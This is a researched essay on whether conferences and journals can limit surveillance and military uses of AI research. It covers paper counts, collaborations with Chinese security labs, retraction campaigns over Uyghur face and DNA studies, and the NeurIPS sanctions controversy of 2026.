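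Castro (2023), in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, complains that privacy advocates invented the term "surveillance technology" to denigrate certain products and defined it too broadly. He was answering Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, not Kalluri and colleagues, but the complaint fits their keyword list. They give a partial reply in their paper, arguing that people who know they could be watched become afraid and censor themselves, so a technology that makes monitoring possible can do harm whatever its stated purpose. In a commentary published with the *Nature* version, Jathan Sadowski agreed that the study reveals "an intimate relationship" between academic research and its use by the military, the police and companies.

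The reply works for a camera system installed in a public square, but it is much weaker for a patent that mentions an office.

### A narrower count

In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a much stricter test. They trained a language-processing model to find the names of research tasks in titles and abstracts, and ran it on English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019.

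Six tasks were counted as surveillance: recognising faces, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system, and finding the same person again at another time or on another camera (person re-identification). About 14,000 of roughly 260,000 papers, or 5.5%, involved at least one of these tasks. The share would still have been below 7% if papers with general terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety" had been included.

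The share hardly changed over the five years, but research on some tasks grew quickly. Papers on person re-identification rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019. Crowd analysis (189 papers in 2019) and face spoofing detection (83) also grew by more than 30% a year. Face recognition grew slowly but remained the largest of the six tasks, with over a thousand papers in 2019.

Researchers in China produced 36% of the surveillance papers in 2015 and 42% in 2019. Over the whole period, they wrote 56% of those on person re-identification. They also wrote more than a third of all computer vision papers, so their large share doesn't mean they were unusually interested in surveillance. Surveillance accounted for about 6% of Chinese computer vision research in 2019, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The study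 probably understates China's share of the total because it leaves out papers in Chinese.

The gap between 5.5% and 90% comes largely from different definitions. Kalluri and colleagues asked whether a technology could extract data about people, while Acharya and colleagues asked whether a paper named one of six tasks. The samples also differ, since the 90% covers only CVPR papers cited in patents. Acharya and colleagues call their count conservative. It excludes methods that help surveillance indirectly, such as removing noise from images, which improves both security footage and ordinary photographs.

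The 5.5% figure is more useful to a venue because it is close to the share program chairs would find if they looked for surveillance papers by topic. But it doesn't measure how many of those papers the police use.

### Joint papers with Chinese police and defence laboratories

Research co-written by a police scientist has clearly reached the police. Most of China's security forces openly published scholarly papers between 2010 and 2019, according to CSET's *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*. The Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, was an exception, with fewer than 50 papers.

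Some of these papers have foreign co-authors. MERICS (2023), a German institute that studies China, lists one on detecting intrusions into computer networks, by researchers from Jiangsu Police Officer College and universities in Britain and Germany. Researchers from a People's Liberation Army university, a Finnish university of applied sciences and other institutions wrote another, on identifying encrypted traffic from VPNs, which people use to get around internet censorship. MERICS found nearly 37,000 joint European and Chinese papers on AI from 2017 to 2022 and reported that many had military or surveillance applications, including target tracking and biometric recognition.

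American researchers collaborate with researchers in China at least as closely. Acharya and colleagues counted 1,894 visual surveillance papers with an American author from 2015 to 2019, and 525 of them, more than a quarter, also had an author in China. CRSI (2026) lists Chinese defence laboratories and their international collaborations, including cases involving American federal funding.

The consultancy Strategy Risks studied two state-backed Chinese laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Together, the laboratories have written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, according to Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). The Shanghai institute's director is a senior scientist at the company that built the policing platform used in Xinjiang. In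 one project, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with Zhejiang Lab on tracking several people through a crowd, with money from the US Navy and the National Science Foundation.

The Human Rights Foundation, which paid for the report, campaigns on the issue. Some of the report's examples are weaker than others. It includes medical imaging research at Stanford on the grounds that the techniques "can be extended" to identifying people on a large scale, which is true of a great deal of imaging research. The American funding is also limited. For the Shanghai institute, the release lists 13 acknowledgements of the National Science Foundation, three of the National Institutes of Health and one of the Navy's research office. The examples are stronger where the method itself identifies or follows people. For instance, Zhejiang Lab was a formal partner in a British programme at the University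 of Bath that, according to the release, focused on recognising people by their walk.

These collaborations are good evidence that academic research reaches institutions involved in surveillance, but they are a poor argument for trying to stop it by refusing the resulting papers. The Chinese partners learn the method while working on the project, months before anyone submits a paper.

### Military money and sponsorship

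Nobody seems to have counted how many machine learning papers acknowledge military funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines funding statements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of the papers from 2018 to 2022, 61% acknowledged some funding. Large technology companies had funded 10% of papers, and public or non-profit bodies 51%. The second group includes both defence agencies and national science foundations, and the study does not separate them. The database also misses some funding statements, so the real totals are higher.

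*The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021) surveyed five years of papers at two conferences on AI in games and found 28 with military funding or co-authors from military organisations. Widder and colleagues report that the Department of Defense provides 42% of Carnegie Mellon's research funding. By default, the university requires that researchers remain free to publish the work this money pays for, so much of that work can lead to conference papers.

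The armed forces sometimes want research papers to be public. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint programme in which the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology release large datasets and set open challenges on them, partly to encourage open-source solutions from academics and companies. A researcher who solves one of these problems may help the Air Force without taking its money, so her paper would have no military funder to declare.

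Companies gain access to research through sponsorship too. Garcia and Katirai examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored CVPR or two other major vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found military ties for 136 and surveillance ties for another 70, or 44% in total. About 30% of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them. One military or surveillance product among many was enough to count as a tie, and one author did most of the classification. Garcia and Katirai accept that sponsorship doesn't prove that a company used any particular research.

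In 2020, a workshop at ECCV ran a competition to make face recognition fairer across gender and skin colour. It attracted 151 participants and more than 1,800 entries. AnyVision, an Israeli company that sells face recognition to the country's authorities, paid for the prizes and helped label the images. Garcia and Katirai argue that a company monitoring Arab communities would naturally want its systems to make fewer mistakes on darker skin. They don't show that AnyVision put a winning method into a product. Still, a reviewer looking for surveillance research would probably have welcomed papers from the competition, because their stated purpose was to reduce bias.

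### What armed forces buy from companies

Little of the large military research budget goes to the kind of work that conferences publish. Basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development spending in 2022, according to figures cited by Widder and colleagues. Most of the rest paid for prototypes and systems for use in the field.

Much of the AI in surveillance and weapons systems comes from companies. The Pentagon's Project Maven, begun in 2017, used Google's help to detect objects in drone footage. Leaked emails revealed in 2018 that Google had tried to hide its role. The project needed object detection methods, which conferences had published openly for years in papers that did not mention drones.

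The same is now happening with language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) searched American procurement databases, defence news and statements from companies including Palantir, Scale AI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It looked for contracts and programmes from 2024 and 2025 involving generative AI for planning, targeting, combining intelligence and making operational decisions. Some of the programmes did not name a language model, so the paper inferred its use from what the system was supposed to do.

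In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed the terms on which the armed forces could use the company's models. The military was negotiating with a supplier over a finished product. Only the two parties to the contract could refuse, and no conference program chair was involved.

The transformer, the neural network design behind military language models, appeared at NeurIPS in 2017 in a paper about machine translation. No venue's current rules would have given a reviewer a reason to refuse it. The later work of gathering data, training a large model and fitting it to a military network happens mostly inside companies. Gnewuch and Ruas note that some important AI developers, including OpenAI, mostly publish through their own channels. Conferences and journals therefore review some of the general ideas behind a military language model, but very little of the work that adapts it for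 military use.

### How much a rule on labelled papers would catch

Surveillance also increasingly relies on general models. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, notes that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language. They can ask it to find a recently repainted vehicle, for example, or one that has driven past the same place several times. A researcher who improves a model's ability to answer questions about video may therefore contribute to police surveillance without considering that use.

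This creates a problem for any rule aimed at papers openly about surveillance or weapons. Suppose a computer vision conference would normally accept 1,000 papers. If they resembled the papers that Acharya and colleagues studied, about 55 would involve one of the six surveillance tasks and about 500 would involve general-purpose tasks such as object detection. For simplicity, assume no paper belongs to both groups, so about 445 would involve neither.

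Nobody knows what share of the papers in each group is used in surveillance or weapons systems. The percentages below are guesses, chosen so that a surveillance paper is much more likely to be used than a general one.

| Kind of paper | Papers | Assumed share used in a surveillance or weapons system | Papers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance tasks | 55 | 40% | 22 |
| General-purpose methods | 500 | 15% | 75 |
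| Everything else | 445 | 2% | 9 |
| All papers | 1,000 | | 106 |

If the conference refused all 55 surveillance papers, it would block 22 of the 106 papers that such systems use, or about 21%. It would also refuse 33 papers that no such system uses, perhaps including some audits. Even if such systems used all 55, the rule would block only 55 of the 139 papers in use, or 40%. Authors may also publish refused papers elsewhere, so the rule could block even fewer.

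A narrower rule would exclude fewer papers. If only 11 of the 55 papers stated a police or military purpose, and surveillance or weapons systems used all 11, refusing them would exclude about 10% of the total. The NeurIPS clause on weapons would probably exclude even fewer.

The result depends mostly on the guess about general methods. For surveillance papers to make up half of the papers that systems used, systems could use only 13 of the 500 general papers, or 2.6%. That seems low for a field in which so much research is about detecting things in images. If the conference extended the rule to general-purpose methods, it would refuse 555 papers, including 97 of the 106 but also 458 that no surveillance or weapons system would have used.

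A supporter of refusal could object that the calculation treats every paper as equally useful. A paper on distinguishing Uyghur faces from others probably helps a system that tracks Uyghurs more than another paper on object detection does. If each surveillance paper contributed five times as much as any other, refusing all 55 would remove 57% of the total contribution instead of 21%. Such a large difference is most plausible for rare, specialised tasks such as classifying faces by ethnicity, where the police have few other papers to draw on.

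It is less plausible for person re-identification, the fastest-growing of the larger surveillance tasks. Acharya and colleagues looked at the most cited 2019 paper on the task, which described a network trained to follow people across six cameras in a supermarket. The paper suggested that recent progress came mainly from better general methods for training neural networks, not from methods designed for re-identification. A conference that had refused every re-identification paper could still have published many of the methods that made the tracking work.

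## What retraction campaigns have achieved

Police can draw on few published papers about classifying faces by ethnicity, so retracting one could matter more than it would in most of computer vision. Yves Moreau and others have been trying since 2019 to get one such paper retracted. By March 2024 they had obtained an expression of concern, a correction to that notice, and the removal of one university's name.

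### The Wiley paper on Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces

*Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* appeared online in August 2018 in *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, a Wiley journal. The Chinese government partly funded the work. The researchers photographed 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities, and searched for the parts of the face that best distinguish the three groups. Using the most useful region, which contained the eyes, nose and mouth, they identified the correct group 78% of the time, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

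In May 2019 Os Keyes, a computer science graduate student, drew attention to the paper on Twitter. Curtin University in Australia, where co-author Wanquan Liu worked, responded that it was reviewing how it approved research. Moreau began pressing Wiley for a retraction the same year. In November Wiley defended the paper as "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and added that face recognition research gained from including people who weren't white.

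These researchers wanted to recognise ethnicity, and they reported that the facial regions they had found were unsuitable for ordinary face recognition. The point about including more people would better suit a paper on making face recognition work equally well for everyone. Needham, reporting for Reuters, also quoted the researchers' statement that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security". The statement referred to face recognition in general, and many computer vision papers open with a similar one, but Wiley could hardly treat the paper as unconnected with any application when the researchers had suggested three.

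The authors sent Wiley an undated, unsigned consent form and a letter of approval from Dalian Minzu University, both of which IPVM later obtained. The form described the research as non-commercial but omitted its purpose, which was to recognise the students' ethnicity. The letter was dated two months after the authors submitted the paper. Other journals have acted against papers from a French institute partly because approval came late.

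That September, Wiley and the journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, issued an *Expression of Concern* (2020) about the dates of the photographs and a reused figure, without mentioning consent or surveillance. The authors said they had collected the photographs in 2014, but images from the same dataset had apparently appeared in a 2010 article and in another whose authors gave the date as 2012. The authors also hadn't cited the figure's source or obtained permission to reuse it.

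Curtin concluded in August 2021 that Liu had breached Australia's research code by failing to obtain informed consent and the required ethics approvals. The university asked Wiley to retract the paper and remove Curtin's name from it. *Curtin University lobbies for retraction of unethical AI study* (Belot, 2021) reports that Chris Moran, the deputy vice-chancellor, had made such requests repeatedly. By then Liu had left Curtin. Moran wrote that Liu had become ill during the investigation, refused to respond to some of the allegations and resigned. Sun Yat-sen University, one of China's leading universities, has listed Liu as a professor since May 2021.

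An adverse finding by an author's own university is about the best evidence of misconduct an editor can expect, and COPE accepts clear evidence of misconduct as a reason to retract. Wiley told the BBC that it would conduct another review (*Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted*). It announced the result in January 2022 in a short notice under the paper's own title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022). Wiley left the paper in place but removed Liu's affiliation with Curtin, explaining that the university did not endorse the research. It also stated that the authors had received "ethics and consent approval" from Dalian Minzu University.

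Wiley in effect treated Curtin's finding as a complaint about the use of Curtin's name. But Curtin had also found that the students did not give informed consent, and a letter from another university doesn't resolve that problem.

In March 2024 Wiley issued a *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) after someone outside the journal sent it more information. The corrected version adds a reference to a 2012 master's thesis with at least one similar photograph. Nearly five years after the first complaints, the doubts were still about when the researchers had collected the data.

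The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes many computing journals, decided differently about a later study based on the same photographs, which it retracted from its *Open Journal of the Computer Society*. It gave IPVM two reasons: the face database no longer existed, and the authors "did not respond on whether" they had obtained consent. Wiley had received a consent form, though a poor one. If this difference explains the two decisions, authors can sometimes save a paper by sending inadequate documents instead of none.

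### Eighteen papers in one genetics journal

Moreau has had more success with DNA research. He first campaigned against a Kuwaiti plan to collect DNA from every resident and visitor, which Kuwait abandoned after international criticism. He then turned to China, where he found that more than 20% of the published research on forensic population genetics from 2011 to 2018 concerned Uyghurs, who make up less than 1% of the population.

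Many of these studies measure how common certain DNA markers are in an ethnic group. The police can use these figures to judge whether a match between a suspect and a sample might be a coincidence, and to help guess which group an unknown person belongs to.

In early 2021 one of Moreau's automated searches found a cluster of these papers in *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, a Wiley journal founded to publish medical research. In eight years the journal had published only two forensic genetics studies from outside China. On 14 March Moreau wrote to the editor-in-chief, Suzanne Hart, about 13 papers, and the list later grew to 18. Several of the papers had authors or funding from institutions linked to the Chinese police.

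Hart replied the next day that she was looking into the matter. Moreau heard nothing more for three months, so on 14 June he wrote to the whole editorial board. Several members said they hadn't known the journal had published the papers. Hart told them there had been a death in her family and that a message she had drafted to Moreau had been stuck in her outbox. When a few more weeks passed without an explanation, board members began to resign. Eight of the 25 had left by August, according to The Intercept's *Mass Resignations at Scientific Journal Over Ethically Fraught China Genetics Papers* (2021).

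Joris Veltman, a geneticist on the board, stayed to press for an investigation and took the complaint to Wiley's management. In *Ethics in editorship* (2025), he recalls that Wiley largely kept him and his colleagues "in the dark" for almost three years. Wiley retracted all 18 papers in February 2024, 35 months after Moreau's first email. Veltman then resigned too, unhappy with how the journal had handled the case, while Hart remained editor-in-chief.

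In *Genetics journal retracts 18 papers from China due to human rights concerns*, Hawkins (2024) described the case as probably the largest mass retraction over human rights. The publisher, Wiley, also withdrew the data published with the papers, because the participants had not agreed to share it publicly and others could have used it to identify them.

Withdrawing the data may have had more practical effect than the retractions, since tables of DNA markers are useful even to people who never read the papers. Databases are also supposed to remove records that come from retracted articles, according to *Signs of forced consent* in the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. But the Chinese police have their own samples, so removing data from public databases mainly affects other users. It also leaves minorities less represented in those databases, which could make DNA evidence involving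 them less reliable.

### How many retractions, and how long they take

Pesquisa FAPESP counted 96 forensic genetics papers in question and 30 retractions between 2019 and early 2024 that followed from Moreau's work. Editors had issued 12 of the retractions before Wiley retracted 18 papers from one genetics journal. If all 30 retracted papers were among the 96, the campaign got 31% of them retracted. Excluding that journal's 18 papers, the figure is 12 of 78, or 15%.

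Nobody seems to have published a newer total, but editors had retracted at least six more papers of this kind by the end of 2025. In March 2024 the open-access publisher Frontiers retracted a study of four ethnic groups in Xinjiang. Frontiers explained in its *Retraction* (2024) that the ethics committee that had supposedly approved the work couldn't confirm that it had. In December 2025 Frontiers issued a *Retraction* (2025) of a study of the Qiang people, for which the researchers had not obtained appropriate consent to collect and use identifiable DNA data.

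The other four retractions came from *Scientific Reports* and *Forensic Sciences Research*. Adding all six to the earlier count would give 36, though Moreau may not have prompted every one. Frontiers, for example, did not say who had complained about the Qiang study.

The time taken to handle a complaint can vary widely within a single journal, as it did at *Forensic Sciences Research*. China's Academy of Forensic Science, part of the Ministry of Justice, owns the journal, and Oxford University Press published it from 2023 to 2025. In May 2024, four months after the complaint, the journal retracted a paper on the Xibe minority and another on sequencing mitochondrial DNA. In both cases it explained that the authors had not shown that they had sufficient ethics approval. The paper on Uyghur DNA that involved Danish ethics rules took about two years.

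| Papers | From complaint to decision | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE*, blood samples from Tibetans | 3 months | Retraction | Documents left doubts about consent and ethics approval |
| *Forensic Sciences Research*, Xibe and mitochondrial DNA (2 papers) | 4 months | Retraction | No proof of sufficient ethics approval |
| *Forensic Sciences Research*, five ethnic groups | 11 months | Correction | Authors supplied the missing documents |
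| *Forensic Sciences Research*, Uyghurs | About 2 years | Retraction | Publisher couldn't establish whether the work had needed approval |
| *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* (18 papers) | 35 months | Retraction | Consent documents didn't match the research |
| *WIREs*, faces of three minorities | No retraction after almost 5 years | Expression of concern | Doubts about the date of the data, and a reused figure |

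These are mostly the cases that editors finished investigating. When Pesquisa FAPESP reported on the campaign in 2024, journals had been investigating at least 70 other papers for more than two years without reaching a decision. Moreau says such delays amount to "editorial misconduct".

Wiley told Hawkins that investigating many papers takes time because its staff have to coordinate with authors and institutions and translate documents. This reasonably explains why 18 papers took longer than one, but not why Moreau waited months for a proper reply from the journal.

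Publishers also have commercial reasons to be cautious. David Curtis, who edited another Wiley genetics journal, resigned in 2020 after the company refused to publish a letter about boycotting papers from China. He told *The Guardian* that senior managers had worried about problems for Wiley's office in China. His account concerns a letter rather than an investigation, so it is only weak evidence that business interests slowed the retractions.

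### When nobody writes to the editors

Another campaign concerned research that may have used organs from executed prisoners. In 2019 Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist at Macquarie University in Australia, and her colleagues identified 445 papers on organ transplants in China. The papers contained no statement of whether donors had consented and no assurance that the organs did not come from executed prisoners. Rogers and her colleagues called for the papers to be retracted.

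Six years later, journals had retracted 44 of the 445 papers, about 10%, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature*. At least 17 papers that received an expression of concern in 2019 or 2020 still had no final decision.

Rogers and her team published their findings but did not follow up with the journals. In late 2024 and 2025, a volunteer named Simone Francis emailed every journal on the list. Some editors ignored her, but 13 retractions in 2025 cited the 2019 study, and Rogers thinks the emails may explain the increase. Elsevier, which published eight of the retracted papers, said an earlier message from Francis's organisation, in August 2023, had prompted it to act. It said it had not known about the issue before then, although newspapers had covered the study four years earlier.

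Persistent complaints therefore seem to matter. But one Wiley journal accounted for most of Moreau's retractions, while the transplant papers were spread across 173 journals, so each complaint about them concerned only two or three papers on average. Outside the Wiley journal, Moreau's success rate was not much higher than Rogers's.

The transplant cases also suggest that a serious accusation isn't enough to make editors act quickly. A journal that published research on organs taken from murdered prisoners would have a stronger reason to retract it than almost any computer vision conference ever will. The Elsevier and Karger journals that retracted papers in 2025 did so after their editors had asked the authors for more information and received no reply.

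### The reasons editors give

Moreau and Rogers object to serious abuses by the Chinese state, but editors nearly always retract papers because consent or ethics approval is missing or doubtful. The abuse and the grounds for retraction are largely the same in transplant research, since the alleged abuse is that doctors took organs from people who hadn't agreed. They can differ widely in surveillance research, because the people harmed may never have taken part in the study.

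Papers with police authors are the best test of whether editors consider anything besides consent and ethics approval. The study of nearly 38,000 men that *Human Genetics* retracted in 2021 had several authors with ties to the police. The editors cited doubts about informed consent, according to The Intercept (2021). Retraction Watch described a 2020 case in which three authors came from a police bureau under sanctions, and the journal cited missing ethics approval. Elsevier gave a similar reason for retracting a study of Uyghurs and Kazakhs in 2023. People familiar with that research told Radio Free Asia they believed the samples had been taken under duress (*Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend*).

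The editors of *Scientific Reports* mentioned a police officer's possible presence when they retracted the study by Zhan and colleagues, but even they treated it as a problem of consent. Co-author Dennis McNevin of the University of Technology Sydney had told *Nature* that it was "not unusual for police to help facilitate" such research. He is probably right about how forensic genetics usually works, but a blood donor in Xinjiang may feel much less able to refuse a police officer than a donor in Sydney would.

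Editors may share the campaigners' concerns but cite consent as the ground for retraction because it's easier to defend. They can compare a consent form with the study, while a finding that a paper assists persecution would require evidence about the police and could provoke a political dispute. Authors often contest even a finding about consent. The Qiang and Xibe papers, for example, were retracted although their authors disagreed with the decisions.

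Wiley's retraction of a study of Han Chinese, the country's majority, in Jilin province suggests that it really was checking consent documents. In its *Retraction* (2024) of that study, Wiley cited "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported", the same words it used in its *Retraction* (2024) of a paper on the Hui, a Muslim minority. Editors who only wanted a polite way to remove research on persecuted minorities would have had less reason to retract the Jilin study. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Chinese police also collect DNA from Han men, and a campaigner could object to that too.

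Moreau had asked for much more than a check of documents. In his first email about the genetics journal, he asked the editor to assess the papers against the principles of avoiding harm and acting justly, and against the standards for vulnerable groups in the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research. When Wiley asked authors and ethics boards about consent procedures, Moreau told The Intercept that this was too narrow. He thought the journal should consider whether to publish any research on vulnerable minorities in which the authorities persecuting them had taken part.

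Journals can also settle questions about ethics approval without a retraction. *Forensic Sciences Research* issued an expression of concern in September 2024 about a study of five ethnic groups in China. The authors then produced proof of ethics approval, and the journal corrected their ethics statement (*Correction to*, 2025) instead of retracting the study. The approval came from the ethics committee of the Academy of Forensic Science, which also owned the journal. An independent committee might have reached the same decision, but the academy is part of the justice ministry, so its approval is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about the Chinese police.

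MDPI, another large publisher, investigated seven papers in its journal *Genes* after Moreau questioned them, and found no ethical flaws. One of the papers had authors who worked for an academy under the Ministry of Justice. The complaints produced no retractions, but they seem to have influenced how MDPI treated later submissions, since in 2021 it introduced extra checks for research on vulnerable groups.

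Retraction can still punish authors, whatever reason an editor gives. Hawkins reports that the Chinese government had ordered universities to list all their articles retracted in the previous three years, with a deadline only days after Wiley's announcement. The order wasn't aimed at police genetics. Journals worldwide issued nearly 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, about three-quarters of them for papers with a Chinese co-author, so Moreau's cases would have been a tiny part of those lists.

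### Public photographs and research without participants

Much machine learning research uses existing photographs, so the researchers never meet the people in them. Editors have sometimes applied rules on consent and approval to this research too.

In January 2020, four months before the Harrisburg announcement, Springer's *Journal of Big Data* published another paper on recognising criminals from their faces. In *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, Hashemi and Hall trained neural networks to tell police mugshots from other photographs of faces. The journal retracted the paper later that year because Hashemi and Hall had not sought approval from an ethics committee before using people's biometric data.

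The lack of ethics approval was much easier to fix than the faults the Coalition for Critical Technology had found in the Harrisburg study. Another team could repeat the experiment without breaking the editors' rule if it first obtained approval or a ruling that none was needed. In the United States, federal rules exempt much research on publicly available information from full ethics review.

Springer Nature went further over a dataset of children's photographs. In 2019 a retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 pictures of children from websites about autism and posted them as a dataset, with half the children labelled autistic. Researchers used it to train neural networks to recognise autism from faces. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that the publisher audited its own publications and decided to retract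 38. It began acting within about a month of learning of the dataset, much faster than publishers did in most of the cases Moreau raised.

The engineer had told an earlier critic that he had respected privacy because the images were public. Springer Nature rejected that reasoning because neither the children nor their families had agreed to take part in research. It also removed 37 of the 38 publications, leaving only the retraction note and basic details such as the title for each. Retraction can therefore make a method unavailable from the publisher, though copies may survive elsewhere.

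A campaigner might use this case against papers on recognising or following people, because many of the models in them were trained on images collected without consent. But Springer Nature also objected that the results were unreliable because nobody could check whether the children had autism, which probably made the decision easier. A system that accurately follows a person between cameras doesn't have this problem. Researchers can also avoid the consent objection by filming paid volunteers or training on computer-generated people, and the police could use the method just as well.

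Campaigners have even fewer grounds for seeking the retraction of most weapons research, and none of the retractions in these campaigns involved a weapon. Suppose a university team publishes a better way to guide a missile towards a moving target. The team tests it in a simulator, reports the results honestly and names the defence ministry that funded the work. The study has no human participants, so it needs neither consent nor approval from an ethics board. Even if a campaigner showed that the ministry planned to use the method in an unjust war, an editor would have no clear ground for retraction under COPE's guidelines.

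NeurIPS could revoke the missile paper if it found that the paper's main goal was to make weapons more lethal. A journal without such a rule can more easily refuse future papers by changing its scope. *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* did this in 2023, while Wiley was still investigating the 18 papers. It now tells authors that it "does not consider studies involving forensic genetic analysis". Editors can apply that rule without deciding whether anyone consented or how the police will use the results.

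Giving up forensic work was a small change for a medical journal, which could send those authors to a specialist publication. Face recognition and tracking are central subjects at CVPR, so a similar rule there would exclude much research unrelated to policing. It would also not affect papers CVPR has already published.

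## Excluding authors and sponsors because of their institution

A conference that couldn't stop accepting face recognition research could still turn away police laboratories and arms makers. Program chairs can look up where authors work, so they could apply such a rule in minutes without guessing how anyone will use a method. Authors couldn't avoid the rule by calling people "objects" in their papers.

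If scientists at a police institute develop a way to track people, the police probably want to use it. The police have the method before any reviewer sees it, so excluding the institute makes more sense as a way to deny the police credit, or to keep the venue out of their work, than as a way to stop them from using the method.

The main drawback is that the rule covers all research by an institution's staff, whatever the subject. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sells surveillance equipment, but its researchers also write about wireless networks and language models. A rule against Huawei would exclude all of their papers, including those written with university students. Some researchers could also evade the rule easily, since a police scientist with a second post at a university could list only the university.

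A rule against a whole country would exclude far more unrelated work. In 2019, about 6% of Chinese computer vision papers involved one of the six surveillance tasks that Acharya and colleagues counted, so a conference that refused every computer vision paper from China would mostly have turned away work on other subjects.

NeurIPS briefly tried something close to a rule excluding institutions in March 2026. Its organisers wanted to obey American sanctions law and made no judgement about surveillance or weapons. The episode is therefore evidence of what happens when a venue excludes institutions, but it doesn't settle whether doing so is morally right.

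### The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

On 23 March, NeurIPS published its handbook for the 2026 conference. The foundation that runs the conference, a non-profit registered in California, said American law barred it from providing "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions. It counted peer review, editing and publishing as services, so it would refuse papers from those people. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), NeurIPS had never explicitly tied submissions to sanctions before.

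The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on the blog yage.ai, explains why the link caused so much trouble. The tool searches several sanctions lists with very different legal effects. Americans may not do business with anyone on the strictest one, the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on another list, which only stops Americans from trading the listed companies' shares. By linking to the whole tool, NeurIPS appeared to ban everyone on either list.

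The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March. It urged Chinese researchers to stop submitting to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, as Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) reports. The federation said it would drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if NeurIPS didn't promptly correct the rule. Chinese universities use that list in promotions and performance reviews.

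The next day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger federation of scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life, according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that the Chinese Association of Automation also told its members not to submit.

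Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to any listed institution, refused to review for the conference. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told The Transmitter that the rule as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive" (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026).

On 27 March, CAST announced that it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. CAST's *Statement* (2026) also barred applicants for its projects from listing that year's NeurIPS papers among their representative achievements.

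NeurIPS apologised and corrected the rule the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. It replaced the link and promised to consider submissions from organisations that are not SDNs. It also said the corrected policy was consistent with its past practice and that of ACM and IEEE.

### Who the corrected rule still excludes

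NeurIPS still refuses papers from Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), the people and organizations on a US sanctions list. Its *Institutional Eligibility* page extends this to anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" one. According to Tang, the list includes about 873 Chinese entities. The page also places the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which maintains the list, in the State Department instead of the Treasury. This small mistake suggests that people who run conferences are unfamiliar with sanctions law.

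The word "affiliated" could exclude people with no part in any abuse. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, which oversees a university, has been on the SDN list since 2020, so NeurIPS might have to refuse a paper on cotton diseases from that university. The rule doesn't specify whether a visiting post, a past job or one co-author is enough.

The corrected rule also readmits some of the companies that most worry campaigners against surveillance. The Wire China names SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk among the companies that the mistaken rule appeared to exclude. All three make face recognition systems, and the US Treasury put them on the list that restricts share trading in December 2021 because of their role in surveillance. The Treasury said SenseTime had developed software that could identify Uyghurs. The legal effect of a listing therefore doesn't depend on how closely a company's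 research is tied to surveillance, and a venue that wanted to act against such research would need its own list.

American law may not require even the narrower rule. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting certain sanctioned people speak at public conferences was not a prohibited service, but only under narrow conditions. In 2004, it reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, so IEEE could keep editing papers from Iran and Cuba. But those authors weren't necessarily SDNs, so the 2004 decision doesn't settle the matter.

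Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should say whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. That modest step would let authors see which exclusions the law requires and which the organisers chose out of caution.

### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

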